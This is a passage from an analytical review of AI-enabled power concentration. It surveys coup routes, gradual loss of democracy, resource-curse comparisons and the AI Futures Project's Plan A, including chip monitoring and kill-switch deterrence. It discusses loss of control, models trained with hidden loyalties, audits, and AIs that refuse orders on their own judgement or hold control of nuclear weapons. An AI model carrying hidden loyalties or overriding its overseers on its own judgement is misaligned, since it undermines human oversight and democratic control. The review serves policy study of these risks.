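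*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous follow-up in Forethought's newsletter, reaches a similar conclusion about which route is more dangerous. It gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Only about 8 percentage points come from company leaders acting without one, mainly because their own government could anticipate and stop them. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so its ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total. The 23 percent also can't be compared directly with Davidson's 10 percent, which is about one country and doesn't assume that alignment is solved.

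The two largest routes in this ranking are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. A longer democratic lead makes the first less likely but could make the second more rewarding. Davidson considers China and Russia to be at greater risk of an executive coup than the United States, because their rulers have already removed most of the checks on their power. The danger of a coup is therefore a good argument for limiting what an elected leader can do with a lead, but a poor one for letting an autocracy lead.

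### Which safeguards cost lead time

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for legitimate use, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to AI so that no small group gets too far ahead. They acknowledge that many of these measures would reduce productivity, though they don't express the loss in months. The last column of the table draws on their remarks and adds the measures' probable effects on a race.

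| Safeguard | How it would help | Likely effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law and refuses partisan work for the government | It could refuse illegal orders as a soldier might | Small, unless vague or overcautious rules get in the way of research |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff could warn the public | Almost none |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Outsiders could find what the company had hidden | Some delay, and more people would know the company's secrets |
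| Separate human teams for each stage of development | No executive could alter a model alone | Large once AI could do the work faster without them |
| Access for staff, auditors, legislators of all parties and trusted allies | Nobody would have a monopoly on the best advice | Rivals would have more chances to steal or copy the models |
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | One disloyal system could not control the armed forces | Duplicated work, with chips divided among companies |

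The easy safeguards are worth adopting whatever one thinks of the race, but they are probably not enough. AI that obeys the law offers least protection against an elected leader who changes the law. It could also be too obedient. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and Davidson agreed that governments could accidentally settle how strictly AI should obey the law when they automate their armies. He later suggested another fairly easy measure, in which companies would securely deposit copies of their models for future testing. A plotter would then have to worry about any detection method invented in the coming years.

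Wider access conflicts most directly with protecting the lead. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would greatly reduce insiders' advantage, but Chinese laboratories can distil models that are on sale, which Anthropic wants to stop. Davidson and colleagues would keep weapons research away from the public and give the most dangerous abilities only to several trusted bodies. This would give up less of the lead, but somebody would have to choose the bodies.

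They had particular hopes for contracts between AI companies and governments, because a contract could limit what officials did with a model and a government couldn't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon dispute weakened that hope within a year, when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted the department's terms. Having several suppliers protects a country against a hidden loyalty in one of them, but it also lets the government look for a company that won't refuse. Contractual limits would need the force of law, or at least the support of all the leading companies, to survive such pressure.

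Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They reply that many of the people who might seize power could be opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. They also hope for a broad agreement now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, since even powerful people would want protection from one another. This incentive weakens as one company or president pulls ahead, because whoever is ahead has less to fear from the others.

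## Loss of democracy without a coup

A coup requires someone who decides to take power and who might fail. A democracy could also lose its substance while officials obey the law and elections happen on schedule. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, allows for both in a personal essay published on Windows on Theory in July 2026. The essay imagines that the arrival of advanced AI has gone badly wrong by 2030. Barak doesn't mean the date literally and would accept 2035 or 2040, and he thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well.

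### Authoritarian rule from inside or outside

Barak sorts the bad outcomes into five families, which can overlap:

- **Catastrophic misuse.** People use AI for a devastating cyberattack, or to cause biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm.
- **Loss of control.** AI disempowers humanity or harms people on a vast scale.
- **Concentration of power among a few people.** Extreme inequality hands the rich most of the political power, or bad actors use AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states.
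- **A geopolitical shift towards authoritarianism.** Autocracies come to control the United States and other democracies, or to hold great power over them.
- **A "hot mess".** Many smaller failures add up to disaster without any single cause. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely take this form.

Scenarios that rest on the premise usually include the danger from foreign autocracies. Barak adds authoritarian government at home as another way Americans could lose their freedom. If autocracies came to dominate, claim 1, that developers in democracies hold the frontier, would probably have failed. An American government that turned authoritarian would mean the failure of claim 3, that the leading democracies stay democracies, perhaps without any loss of the lead in AI.

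Reserving the strongest models for the government and a few trusted parties keeps them away from terrorists and rival states, but it also leaves citizens with weaker AI than the people who govern them. Barak worries most about concentrated power, so he wants narrow safety restrictions that address measurable risks.

His sketch of a hot mess shows how much democratic control could be lost without a usurper. Job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and companies save their scarce compute for their most lucrative customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and bars new models from general release, partly because it wants the compute for itself. From then on, frontier AI serves only the laboratories' own research and national security. China begins a secret programme, and eventually one side believes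 it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Until that last step, the United States could be ahead in AI, with its elections running normally. But its citizens would know about the best systems mostly through rumours, so they could hardly have a real say over them.

### Tax agents who never resign

Barak's example of AI turning a democracy authoritarian is a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", named after the American tax authority. He introduced it in March 2026, during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory). He compares the agents with the bureaucracies that earlier regimes needed to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, one percent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, besides its full-time staff. The Soviet KGB went through several purges to keep its own people loyal.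 AI agents that never leak or resign would need no purges, because they would obey whoever controlled their training or instructions.

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much protection a large human staff provides against abuse of power. Suppose an illegal programme of tax audits needs 200 officials, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 2 percent. If AI does the work and only five people need to know, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

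Barak points out that none of this requires progress in robotics, because the government already has a monopoly on violence. Locked-up helicopters and slow military procurement, which Steckler cites as obstacles to a takeover, therefore provide little protection here. An agency that works mainly with records and letters could automate long before an army.

In a post on Windows on Theory, Barak gives three reasons to take the danger seriously. Existing law doesn't anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying people in anonymous data or making high-stakes decisions about millions of people. Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not be able to restrain an executive that uses it to act faster. And if only a few people can use the most advanced models, unequal access to compute could lead to unequal political power. All of these conditions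 can arise without anyone planning them, though a leader with bad intentions could exploit them.

#### Monitors instead of heroes

Davidson and colleagues hoped that AI could refuse illegal orders as a soldier might. Anthropic included a similar hope in its document on Claude's intended character, which has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the goal but thinks a defence that relies on a model's character is "doomed to fail".

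His objection is partly moral. He believes Edward Snowden's disclosures benefited American civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaked classified information on its own judgement, and he considers it undemocratic for a company to build one. He also doubts that AI would recognise a power grab, because a model in a classified facility has only the information its users give it, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armed forces also need systems that behave predictably, so he expects them to press for models that refuse less.

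Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. The lack of context that makes AI a poor judge is an advantage in a monitor. Its operators can erase its memory after each inspection, so they could show it more secrets than they would show a human inspector. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. For this to work, oversight bodies need strong AI of their own, and Barak wants the press and ordinary citizens to have it too.

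A monitor can find an abuse but can't stop it. If it reports to an inspector whom the president can dismiss, the finding may go no further. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions also decides what it looks for. Barak says such rules should come from the democratic process rather than from AI companies, which in practice leaves much of the work to Congress, one of the branches he considers too slow. This is a difficulty but not a fatal one, because Congress doesn't have to match the executive's daily pace to pass a single law giving courts, legislators and auditors models as good as the executive's.

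#### Why Barak still wants the lead

Barak worries about American government, but he still wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep a "qualitative edge". He hopes China and the United States can both prosper, but he thinks a world dominated by China under its present regime wouldn't be free. He thinks export controls can give the democracies more time, but that they mainly need more compute, energy and talent of their own. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

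He also notes that the Chinese public is far more positive about AI, and that political opposition could slow American progress. He proposes giving people tangible benefits and addressing their fears about jobs. If he is right, how the gains are shared at home affects the lead as well as democracy, because voters who get nothing from AI may vote against it.

### Elections that continue but stop mattering

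Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, puts more weight than Davidson does on gradual ways of losing democracy. Qureshi, who interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up her concern as whether elections will matter at all, rather than who will win them. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2026, she describes roughly this sequence:

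1. AI becomes able to do most human work. A few companies and governments gain the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of extra workers, while everyone else's capacity stays about the same.
2. AI also replaces the staff inside those organisations, so a very small number of people direct all that labour.
3. The organisations use it to compete for influence, by turning public opinion against opponents and by striking deals with anyone who might obstruct them.
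4. Small groups within the political parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems from the big technology companies. The systems are biased, and the candidates who get through approve of what the companies are doing.
5. Most voters no longer have jobs and live on what the state gives them. The candidate who promises the most wins, and people go along with it because they are getting richer.
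6. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public reads and believes.

In the extreme version, only a handful of people make the decisions that matter. In a milder version, a fairly broad set of organisations makes them, but elections still have little effect on what happens next. In both cases the country meets the weak reading of claim 3, which requires only free elections, at least until the biased nominations make it doubtful that the elections are free.

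Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours includes an invented case in which the race with China contributes heavily to the loss of American democracy. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the compute behind American AI. The proposal is quietly dropped after the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology and subtly favour it, predict that blocking the merger would collapse the economy and let China pull ahead. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated, and the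 executives could openly seize control of the council but don't need to.

The United States leads throughout this story, and an elected president is in office. A large lead doesn't restore his power, because he knows the country's position only from advice that Apex controls. An independent source of advice might have saved his proposal, which is a reason to give Congress and the courts AI from different suppliers.

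The fourth step of Hadshar's sequence is the weakest, because a party that let a disliked company pick its candidates would give its opponents a strong campaign issue. Hadshar answers that voters may not see what is happening, because events will move so fast that people need AI to follow them. Voters may also care more about other things, such as bigger payments from the state or legal rights for the AI companions they are dating. Qureshi was sceptical, citing research that found most people still rely on mainstream news and are hard to mislead. Hadshar expects AI to replace those sources as the way people learn about the world, but she grants that this might improve public understanding instead. She worries less about the average voter than about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information. Journalists and the court are also the people a society could most easily supply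 with independent AI.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Hadshar's story rests on an economic argument that the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho had made at length. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) presents the argument in prose rather than as a mathematical model, and describes the outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

In his account, the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's work. European elites of the 19th and 20th centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states partly because they feared riots and strikes, which would have stopped the factories. They also had a selfish interest in schools and hospitals because they needed skilled, healthy workers. Even a feudal lord relied on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and owed the peasants protection in return for their labour. If AI and robots can do all this work, the owners of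 capital lose their reason to compromise. AI surveillance would also make protest harder, and limitless virtual entertainment might make it less tempting.

People who lose their jobs stop paying income tax just as they start to need help from the state. Carvalho expects the government to strike a deal in which the AI companies pay more of the tax and gain influence over how the government spends it.

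Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and 20 percent from AI companies. A general strike that halves what people pay costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, the same strike costs it 10 percent, and the government may worry more about a single large AI company threatening to move abroad than about a million strikers.

In Carvalho's worst case, which is much more extreme, elites withdraw into automated estates and leave everyone else to die. His economic argument doesn't establish that they would be that indifferent. The loss of bargaining power is more plausible, and it could happen even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it. Davidson's preference for several competing companies is a good defence against a coup, but it wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power.

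#### The comparison with oil states

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from April 2025 by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this future with countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries often have worse government and poorer citizens than their resources would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think states invest in people because people bring in revenue and because they can threaten the rulers' hold on power, by voting or revolting. A state funded by natural resources has less need of the revenue its people bring in, and one funded by AI might have none. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

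Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers in states like Oman were generous because they faced a credible threat of revolt. If AI makes revolt hopeless, rulers will lose that reason to be generous. Oman also shows that a state can provide good public services without giving its citizens a say in government.

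Norway is the most encouraging exception. It has used its oil to build a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and has remained one of the world's strongest democracies. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, long before anyone found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti supports the idea that this order matters, finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This evidence suggests that today's democracies have a decent chance of surviving an AI windfall.

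Hadshar offers a less comforting explanation on 80,000 Hours, which is that Norway may have stayed democratic because its government still needed taxpayers. By her rough figures, oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue, compared with 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway had both good institutions and a moderate dependence on oil, so its example can't show which one mattered. The test would be a strong democracy that drew nearly all its revenue from one industry, which is roughly what Hadshar expects AI to create.

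AI also differs from oil in two ways that have opposite effects. An oil field keeps its value with little effort, while an AI company must keep investing or lose its customers to a better model. A government that depends on several competing AI companies may therefore have more freedom than one that depends on a single oil field. However, The Intelligence Curse points out that AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out. The prospect of running out of oil gives sensible rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them.

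If the comparison holds at all, it is a problem for the premise, because the country that wins the AI race would be in the position of one that discovers oil. Its companies would earn the most from AI, so its government would have the best chance of financing itself without relying on its citizens. A commanding lead would protect Americans from foreign autocrats but weaken one of their own government's reasons to listen to them. Much would depend on whether the United States has the kind of institutions that protected Norway's democracy, and V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy.

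### What voters could still do

The main reply to these arguments is that people who keep the vote don't need economic leverage, because they can elect a government that taxes AI companies, regulates them and shares out the proceeds. Barak relies on this when he argues that a permanent underclass isn't tenable in a democracy, and he adds that rapid growth would make a bigger safety net affordable. Qureshi points out that retired and unemployed people already vote and have their interests represented, although they contribute little to production.

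This is a good reply to the claim that people without jobs must end up destitute, and Hadshar herself expects some redistribution by default. But pensioners are an imperfect precedent, because the workers who fund pensions expect to need one themselves. After full automation, almost the whole electorate would depend on money from a few companies that don't expect to need such support.

Voting is enough to preserve democracy only if winning an election still brings control of the state. A new president may change little, even after an easy win, if government agencies run on AI loyal to someone else or if the president relies on one company's models for information. Voters must also ask for power, not just money. In Hadshar's story, they get the payments they vote for, but nobody campaigns on the checks and balances they will need later.

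Elections must also take place, and soon enough to matter. A government that cancelled one today would face strikes and economic damage. Hadshar doesn't think cancellation is the most likely danger, but she asks what consequences it would have for a government whose economy and army no longer needed people. If AI progress is very fast, four years between presidential elections may be too long even if none is cancelled.

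Finally, voters must be able to tax the companies that profit from AI. Americans are well placed to do so because the leading companies are in their country. Germans or Canadians could vote unanimously to tax American AI and still collect very little. Carvalho notes that a company can shift its profits to a tax haven. The American AI industry might also threaten to withhold its systems, which he compares to a national strike imposed from outside. He therefore wants the other democracies to build their own AI, and argues that this would also benefit the United States, because impoverished allies might drift towards China. If they don't build it, claim 3 could hold in every country of the coalition while most of the coalition's citizens had little power over the leading AI companies.

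Competition between countries makes the reply harder to act on. The Intelligence Curse argues that states can't freely choose how to treat their people because they have to keep up with rivals. In its example from ancient warfare, bronze was so scarce that it armed only a small chariot-riding elite, which came to dominate. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power spread more widely. A government that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might likewise fear falling behind. A comfortable lead would weaken that excuse. This is probably the best argument that the lead itself could help keep a democracy responsive, provided its leaders stopped invoking the race.

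Much depends on whether voters act while they still have other leverage. Hadshar thinks some human work, especially manual work, may become more valuable before robots can do it, and that people could use this period to strengthen their institutions. Carvalho would return antitrust law to its original purpose of preventing dangerous concentrations of power, instead of judging mergers mainly by their effect on consumers. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. Random selection would bypass the party nominations that go wrong in Hadshar's story, but the legislators would have somewhat less expertise and be less accountable. They would also still need advice from AI, which would limit their independence to that of the AI advising them.

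## Scenarios that share the lead or give it up

The incentive to seize power in a country is greatest when that country is far ahead in AI, so one way to reduce it is to give up the lead deliberately. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The group expects people to lose control of superintelligent AI if the race continues. If people somehow kept control, a handful of them would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. The group guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each thinks he is the lesser evil.

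In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the meantime, developers publish their research and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Plan A recommends the deal and predicts that the later events would follow from it.

### Checking a deal between rivals

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't one of its listed authors, explains the bargain in *Introducing Plan A*. Washington can't slow down alone, because China would carry on and overtake it. Beijing is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth keeping even if the other side cheats as hard as it can. The two governments take these steps:

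1. They take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so both governments can order them to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to check.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records lead to many of the others. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them.
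3. They move those chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors and monitoring devices can see what the other side is running.
4. They pause all new training runs, then resume them under joint rules after long negotiations, according to a reader's summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*.

The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the deal can delay one for only about that long. Treaties also lapse. Russia and the United States kept nuclear arms treaties in force for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model might eventually need only a computer that a university could afford, which no inspector could reliably find.

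Each side makes its own data centres easy for the other to disable, so that either can punish cheating. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the arrangement for the United States, which puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia. Its chips keep running only while China sends them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres go to Canada.

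Without such a threat, the deal could be more dangerous than no deal. If it collapsed after years of chip production, whoever broke out would have far more compute than anyone has today and could set off a much faster intelligence explosion. Forethought points out that this matters little to someone who already thinks the race is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, but it matters a great deal to someone who puts that risk at 10 percent and expects AI to improve gradually.

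It is doubtful that the threat would work. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, in which both sides can use radar to see that missiles are in the air. The equivalent warning for AI would be a panel of experts agreeing that a training run had become dangerous, and such experts seldom agree. A government could also press the switch for unrelated reasons. For example, if the American economy came to depend on AI chips more than China's did, China might gain by wrecking both countries' chips.

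The monitoring devices don't exist yet either. Alexander thinks they would take one or two years to develop. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the group's own assessment, much of the core work hasn't started or is behind schedule. Perrigo (2026) describes the engineers working on the problem as a small group in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. The lack of devices would make a deal more expensive but wouldn't rule one out. David (in Somerville) (2026) explains in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments that signed a treaty today would probably have to shut data centres down and confirm it with inspectors and satellites. They need the new tools to turn the data centres back on.

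#### Whether both sides would sign

Friedman's main objection is about a bargaining problem that no monitoring device can settle. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. Those are good reasons for Beijing to accept and for Washington to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would have the opposite problem, because Beijing would see it as containment.

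In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which answers another critic, the group says China would agree mainly because the alternative is terrible for it, and that its leaders will realise this as American AI pulls ahead, but they may not. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, drones and robots. If China's leaders think their country is rising, they might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat they don't expect.

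One of the scenario's authors conceded in a comment that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but added that the United States would have more reason to sign if it were losing its lead. That is true, but both countries have to be willing to sign at the same time. The best time for a deal may be when each side thinks it could lose, which Plan A places in 2029.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog raised the opposite worry, that China would sign too readily. China could join to slow America down and run a secret project anyway. The group gives such a project less than a 10 percent chance of success in the scenario. But slowing America may benefit China even if the project fails, and the plan openly offers that slowdown.

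### Spreading power by publishing the research

The deal could have left two governments in charge of AI. The group tries to prevent this with what it calls total research transparency. Frontier developers would publish their algorithms, code and documentation but keep the finished models locked inside the data centres. Companies that had fallen behind could copy the leaders' methods. An executive would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model, because outsiders could follow each step of its training. If a regulator banned a technique, anyone could judge from the evidence whether the ban was fair.

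Plan A narrows both the foreign gap, between countries, and the domestic gap, between insiders and everyone else at home. Most of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues proposed narrow the domestic gap but also reduce the national lead somewhat. Plan A avoids this tradeoff because the United States has already given up the lead.

Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, thinks Plan A guards against the wrong people. He believes that the worst abuses in history came from states rather than companies, and that the plan gives states tools for repression, such as network taps in data centres and the power to shut down 90 percent of the compute used for training. The inspections would reveal a country cheating on the deal, but not a government abusing its own citizens.

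*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that an American president can already take over a company through the Defense Production Act or destroy its revenue with export controls, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can see today. The point about formal powers is fair, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that using such powers against an unwilling company takes time, attracts publicity and leads to lawsuits. A tap that engineers have already installed would remove most of those obstacles.

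Plan A's privacy provisions are its weakest part. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, companies could use chips equal to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100s to run AI with a firm guarantee that nothing is stored, and up to 100 billion H100s' worth to run it without one. There could be a million chips without the guarantee for every chip with it, in an economy where people used AI for nearly everything. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run privately. The author who replied said Plan A would still work with far more private use and without that ban.

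Another commenter objected more broadly that for any plan that spreads power, a nearly identical plan leaves the power with the governments carrying it out, and those governments would prefer the second. The commenter asked why China or the United States would insist on privacy for citizens when neither needs it for the deal.

This is a serious problem for public transparency too. Each government needs to see inside the other's data centres, so the final agreement would probably still include inspections, but neither government needs to let the public see anything. The two could agree to share research records only with each other, which would preserve the arms control but remove most of the protection for democracy. The author accepted that the two governments could start with Plan A and drift towards something more authoritarian, but replied that this could happen under every other plan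 too. The author added that Plan A at least puts frontier AI in more companies and countries.

### What Plan A needs from American democracy

Plan A drops claim 1, that developers in democracies hold the frontier. Chinese companies catch up, helped by the research that American companies publish. Claim 2, that the democracies act as a coalition, hardly matters because the main agreement is between the United States and China. Other countries, which Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", follow the rules in return for AI, data centres and a share of the wealth.

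The plan depends more than most scenarios on claim 3, that the leading democracies stay democracies. In Alexander's account, other countries behave realistically, which includes trying to thwart the United States, but America is wise "by narrative fiat". Its president sees the danger, offers China a deal, and makes good choices afterwards. Later governments must keep the deal until 2040, through the elections of 2032 and 2036. If we assume, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of democratic breakdown each year, American democracy would have an 80 percent chance of lasting the 11 years to 2040.

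The deal itself may be less durable than American democracy. Friedman reports that the individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that as a group they put the chance of such a deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48 percent. If the first figure doesn't already allow for collapse, the chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it largely intact for a decade is only about 2 to 8 percent. Plan A may still be the right recommendation, but with odds this low, its supporters also need a view on what should happen if it fails.

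Friedman also objects that the president in the story acts as if the United States were "a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, states influence construction, and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. In his reading, the plan assumes that the American government can command industry the way China's does, and that China would be open to auditors the way the United States is.

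His objection leads to a dilemma about claim 3. Moving the country's chips and binding its companies might take a president years if he or she went through Congress and the courts, and the story leaves very little time. A president who could do this in months would already have escaped many of the limits that make the United States a liberal democracy. A crisis could speed Congress up, as wars have done, but laws passed in a panic tend to leave the executive with more power than before.

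A reader who admired the plan doubted that the companies would stay private. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the reader argued that a government worried enough about superintelligence to need a deal with China wouldn't leave the technology in private hands, and that a less worried government would have no reason to make the deal. The group doesn't propose nationalisation, and its plan for spreading power depends on having several independent companies. But it imagines an alarmed and popular president, and such a president might nationalise them.

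#### Politics when hardly anyone works

By the mid-2030s, the AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and the two governments keep them at that level while billions of copies work on alignment and other problems. The economy roughly doubles every year. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work. The rest live partly on a citizen's dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

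These are the conditions in which Hadshar and Carvalho expect voters to lose their leverage. In the group's answer, voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters that have earned their trust, so they can see which policies would lead to mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners. This might keep voters from choosing badly, but it gives them no new way to make a government act once it has stopped listening to them. Publishing the research would, however, make it harder for such a government to hide what it was doing with AI.

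#### Who decides, and for whom

An episode set in 2031 shows how much say people have in the scenario. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think it is too dangerous, because testers couldn't check a model that kept acquiring new abilities after its release. Chinese regulators disagree. People all over the world follow the public argument. Then the American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the world bans whatever most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

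*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this leaves out half of any real agreement, the procedure for settling disputes. Two governments that could cripple each other's economies would want such a procedure before they signed. The essay suggests that the two probably couldn't agree on one, since China wouldn't want a group of democracies to outvote it. It also raises in passing the question of whether the United States is still supposed to be a democracy in the story. The AI Futures Project author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that muddling through with public research would still be a big improvement on the present.

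Americans would probably have a real say, because they could read the evidence and vote the president out. Indonesians or Brazilians could read it too, but they could not vote for or against either leader on the telephone call. Claim 4, that control by democracies brings democratic outcomes, no longer applies as worded, because democracies share control with an autocracy. The underlying test of whether people get a real say still applies, and most of the world does not get one.

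Chinese citizens are in the worst position. The group says power would not concentrate in China by default, since China is behind in the race. Friedman replies that this is true only of power over the world's AI frontier. At home, AI could concentrate power further in the Party, which already sees the technology as a way to manage society and strengthen the state. Plan A would help the Party get better AI than it could build alone. Krier raised a similar point when he quoted the plan's promise that the public in both countries can see what regulators are doing, and asked whether the group knew how the Chinese state works. The group dismissed most of that passage as name-calling, and its reply mainly explained why China would sign.

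One possible defence is that the strongest models are supposed to be available to everyone in the world, so Chinese citizens could ask a foreign AI what their own government wouldn't tell them. But the Party already blocks much of the foreign internet, and the bargain gives it no reason to stop.

The ending of Plan A could make this permanent. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the policy layer, so a president or a Chinese leader still makes day-to-day decisions. If somebody attempts a coup, the AI that controls the weapons refuses to help. In the United States, it could replace the soldiers who might once have refused. In China, it would protect an unelected government, and it might have trouble telling a coup from a popular uprising. The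 AIs of Plan A respect existing governments, even undeserving ones, more than the AIs in *AI 2027*, which brought elections to China without asking anyone.

### One project run by several democracies

Forethought has explored sharing the lead among democracies only. *AGI and World Government*, a research note from January 2026, is part of a series on whether governments should develop AGI together. The note is about what would follow if the first AGI project unintentionally became a world government. Forethought describes it as closer to work in progress than a finished paper, and its conclusions as weakly held.

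The governing board of an AGI project must decide what its AI will obey, and the simplest choice is the board itself. If the AI then improves itself quickly and becomes superintelligent before anyone catches up, the board may be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed, and stop them from building superintelligence of their own. The board could still choose to give some of that power away.

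Outsiders would have to act before then. Forethought thinks a government could take over a private company, and that foreign governments could threaten a single country with war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. This pressure works less well against several countries acting together, especially if the group includes the whole chip supply chain. A strong democratic coalition would therefore be the hardest project for the rest of the world to restrain, so it would need the best internal restraints.

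#### If one member stops being a democracy

Forethought prefers a multilateral project largely because, if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Whether they succeed depends on how votes are divided. Forethought suggests fixed, weighted voting shares. With one vote per person, a country could take control by growing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. With one vote per country, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

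Suppose the United States has 40 votes, the European Union 25, Japan 15, and Britain and South Korea 10 each (these shares are invented). An American president then ends fair elections and wants the project's AI to monitor his opponents.

| Decision | More than half the votes | At least two-thirds of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gives the AI new orders | It needs the EU or Japan, or Britain and South Korea together | It needs the EU and one other member, or the other three together |
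| The other members suspend the United States | All four must agree | Impossible |
| The same, if a member can't vote on its own suspension | The EU and one other member, or the other three together | The EU and Japan, or the EU with Britain and South Korea |

The higher threshold makes it harder for the president to misuse the AI but lets him veto his own suspension. Barring a member from voting on its own suspension solves that. If South Korea lost its democracy instead, its 10 votes would matter only when the others were closely divided. Joint control could therefore survive the loss of a small member fairly easily, but it would need rules written specifically for the loss of the largest. An American government would have to accept those rules in advance, while it was still the country the others needed most.

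Voting rights also don't protect the other members if the data centres are in Nevada and guarded by soldiers who answer to the US president. The coalition could borrow a mechanism from Plan A and use chips that run only while they receive encrypted messages from a majority of members. If a country were suspended, its chips would then stop running. It might try to build replacements, but it would need chipmaking machines and components from the members that had suspended it.

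With those provisions, a joint project would be sturdier than Amodei's entente, which has no way to suspend a member. The provisions wouldn't help much if several members stopped being democracies at once. That is a real possibility, since the same AI systems would be replacing officials and workers in all of them.

#### People outside the coalition

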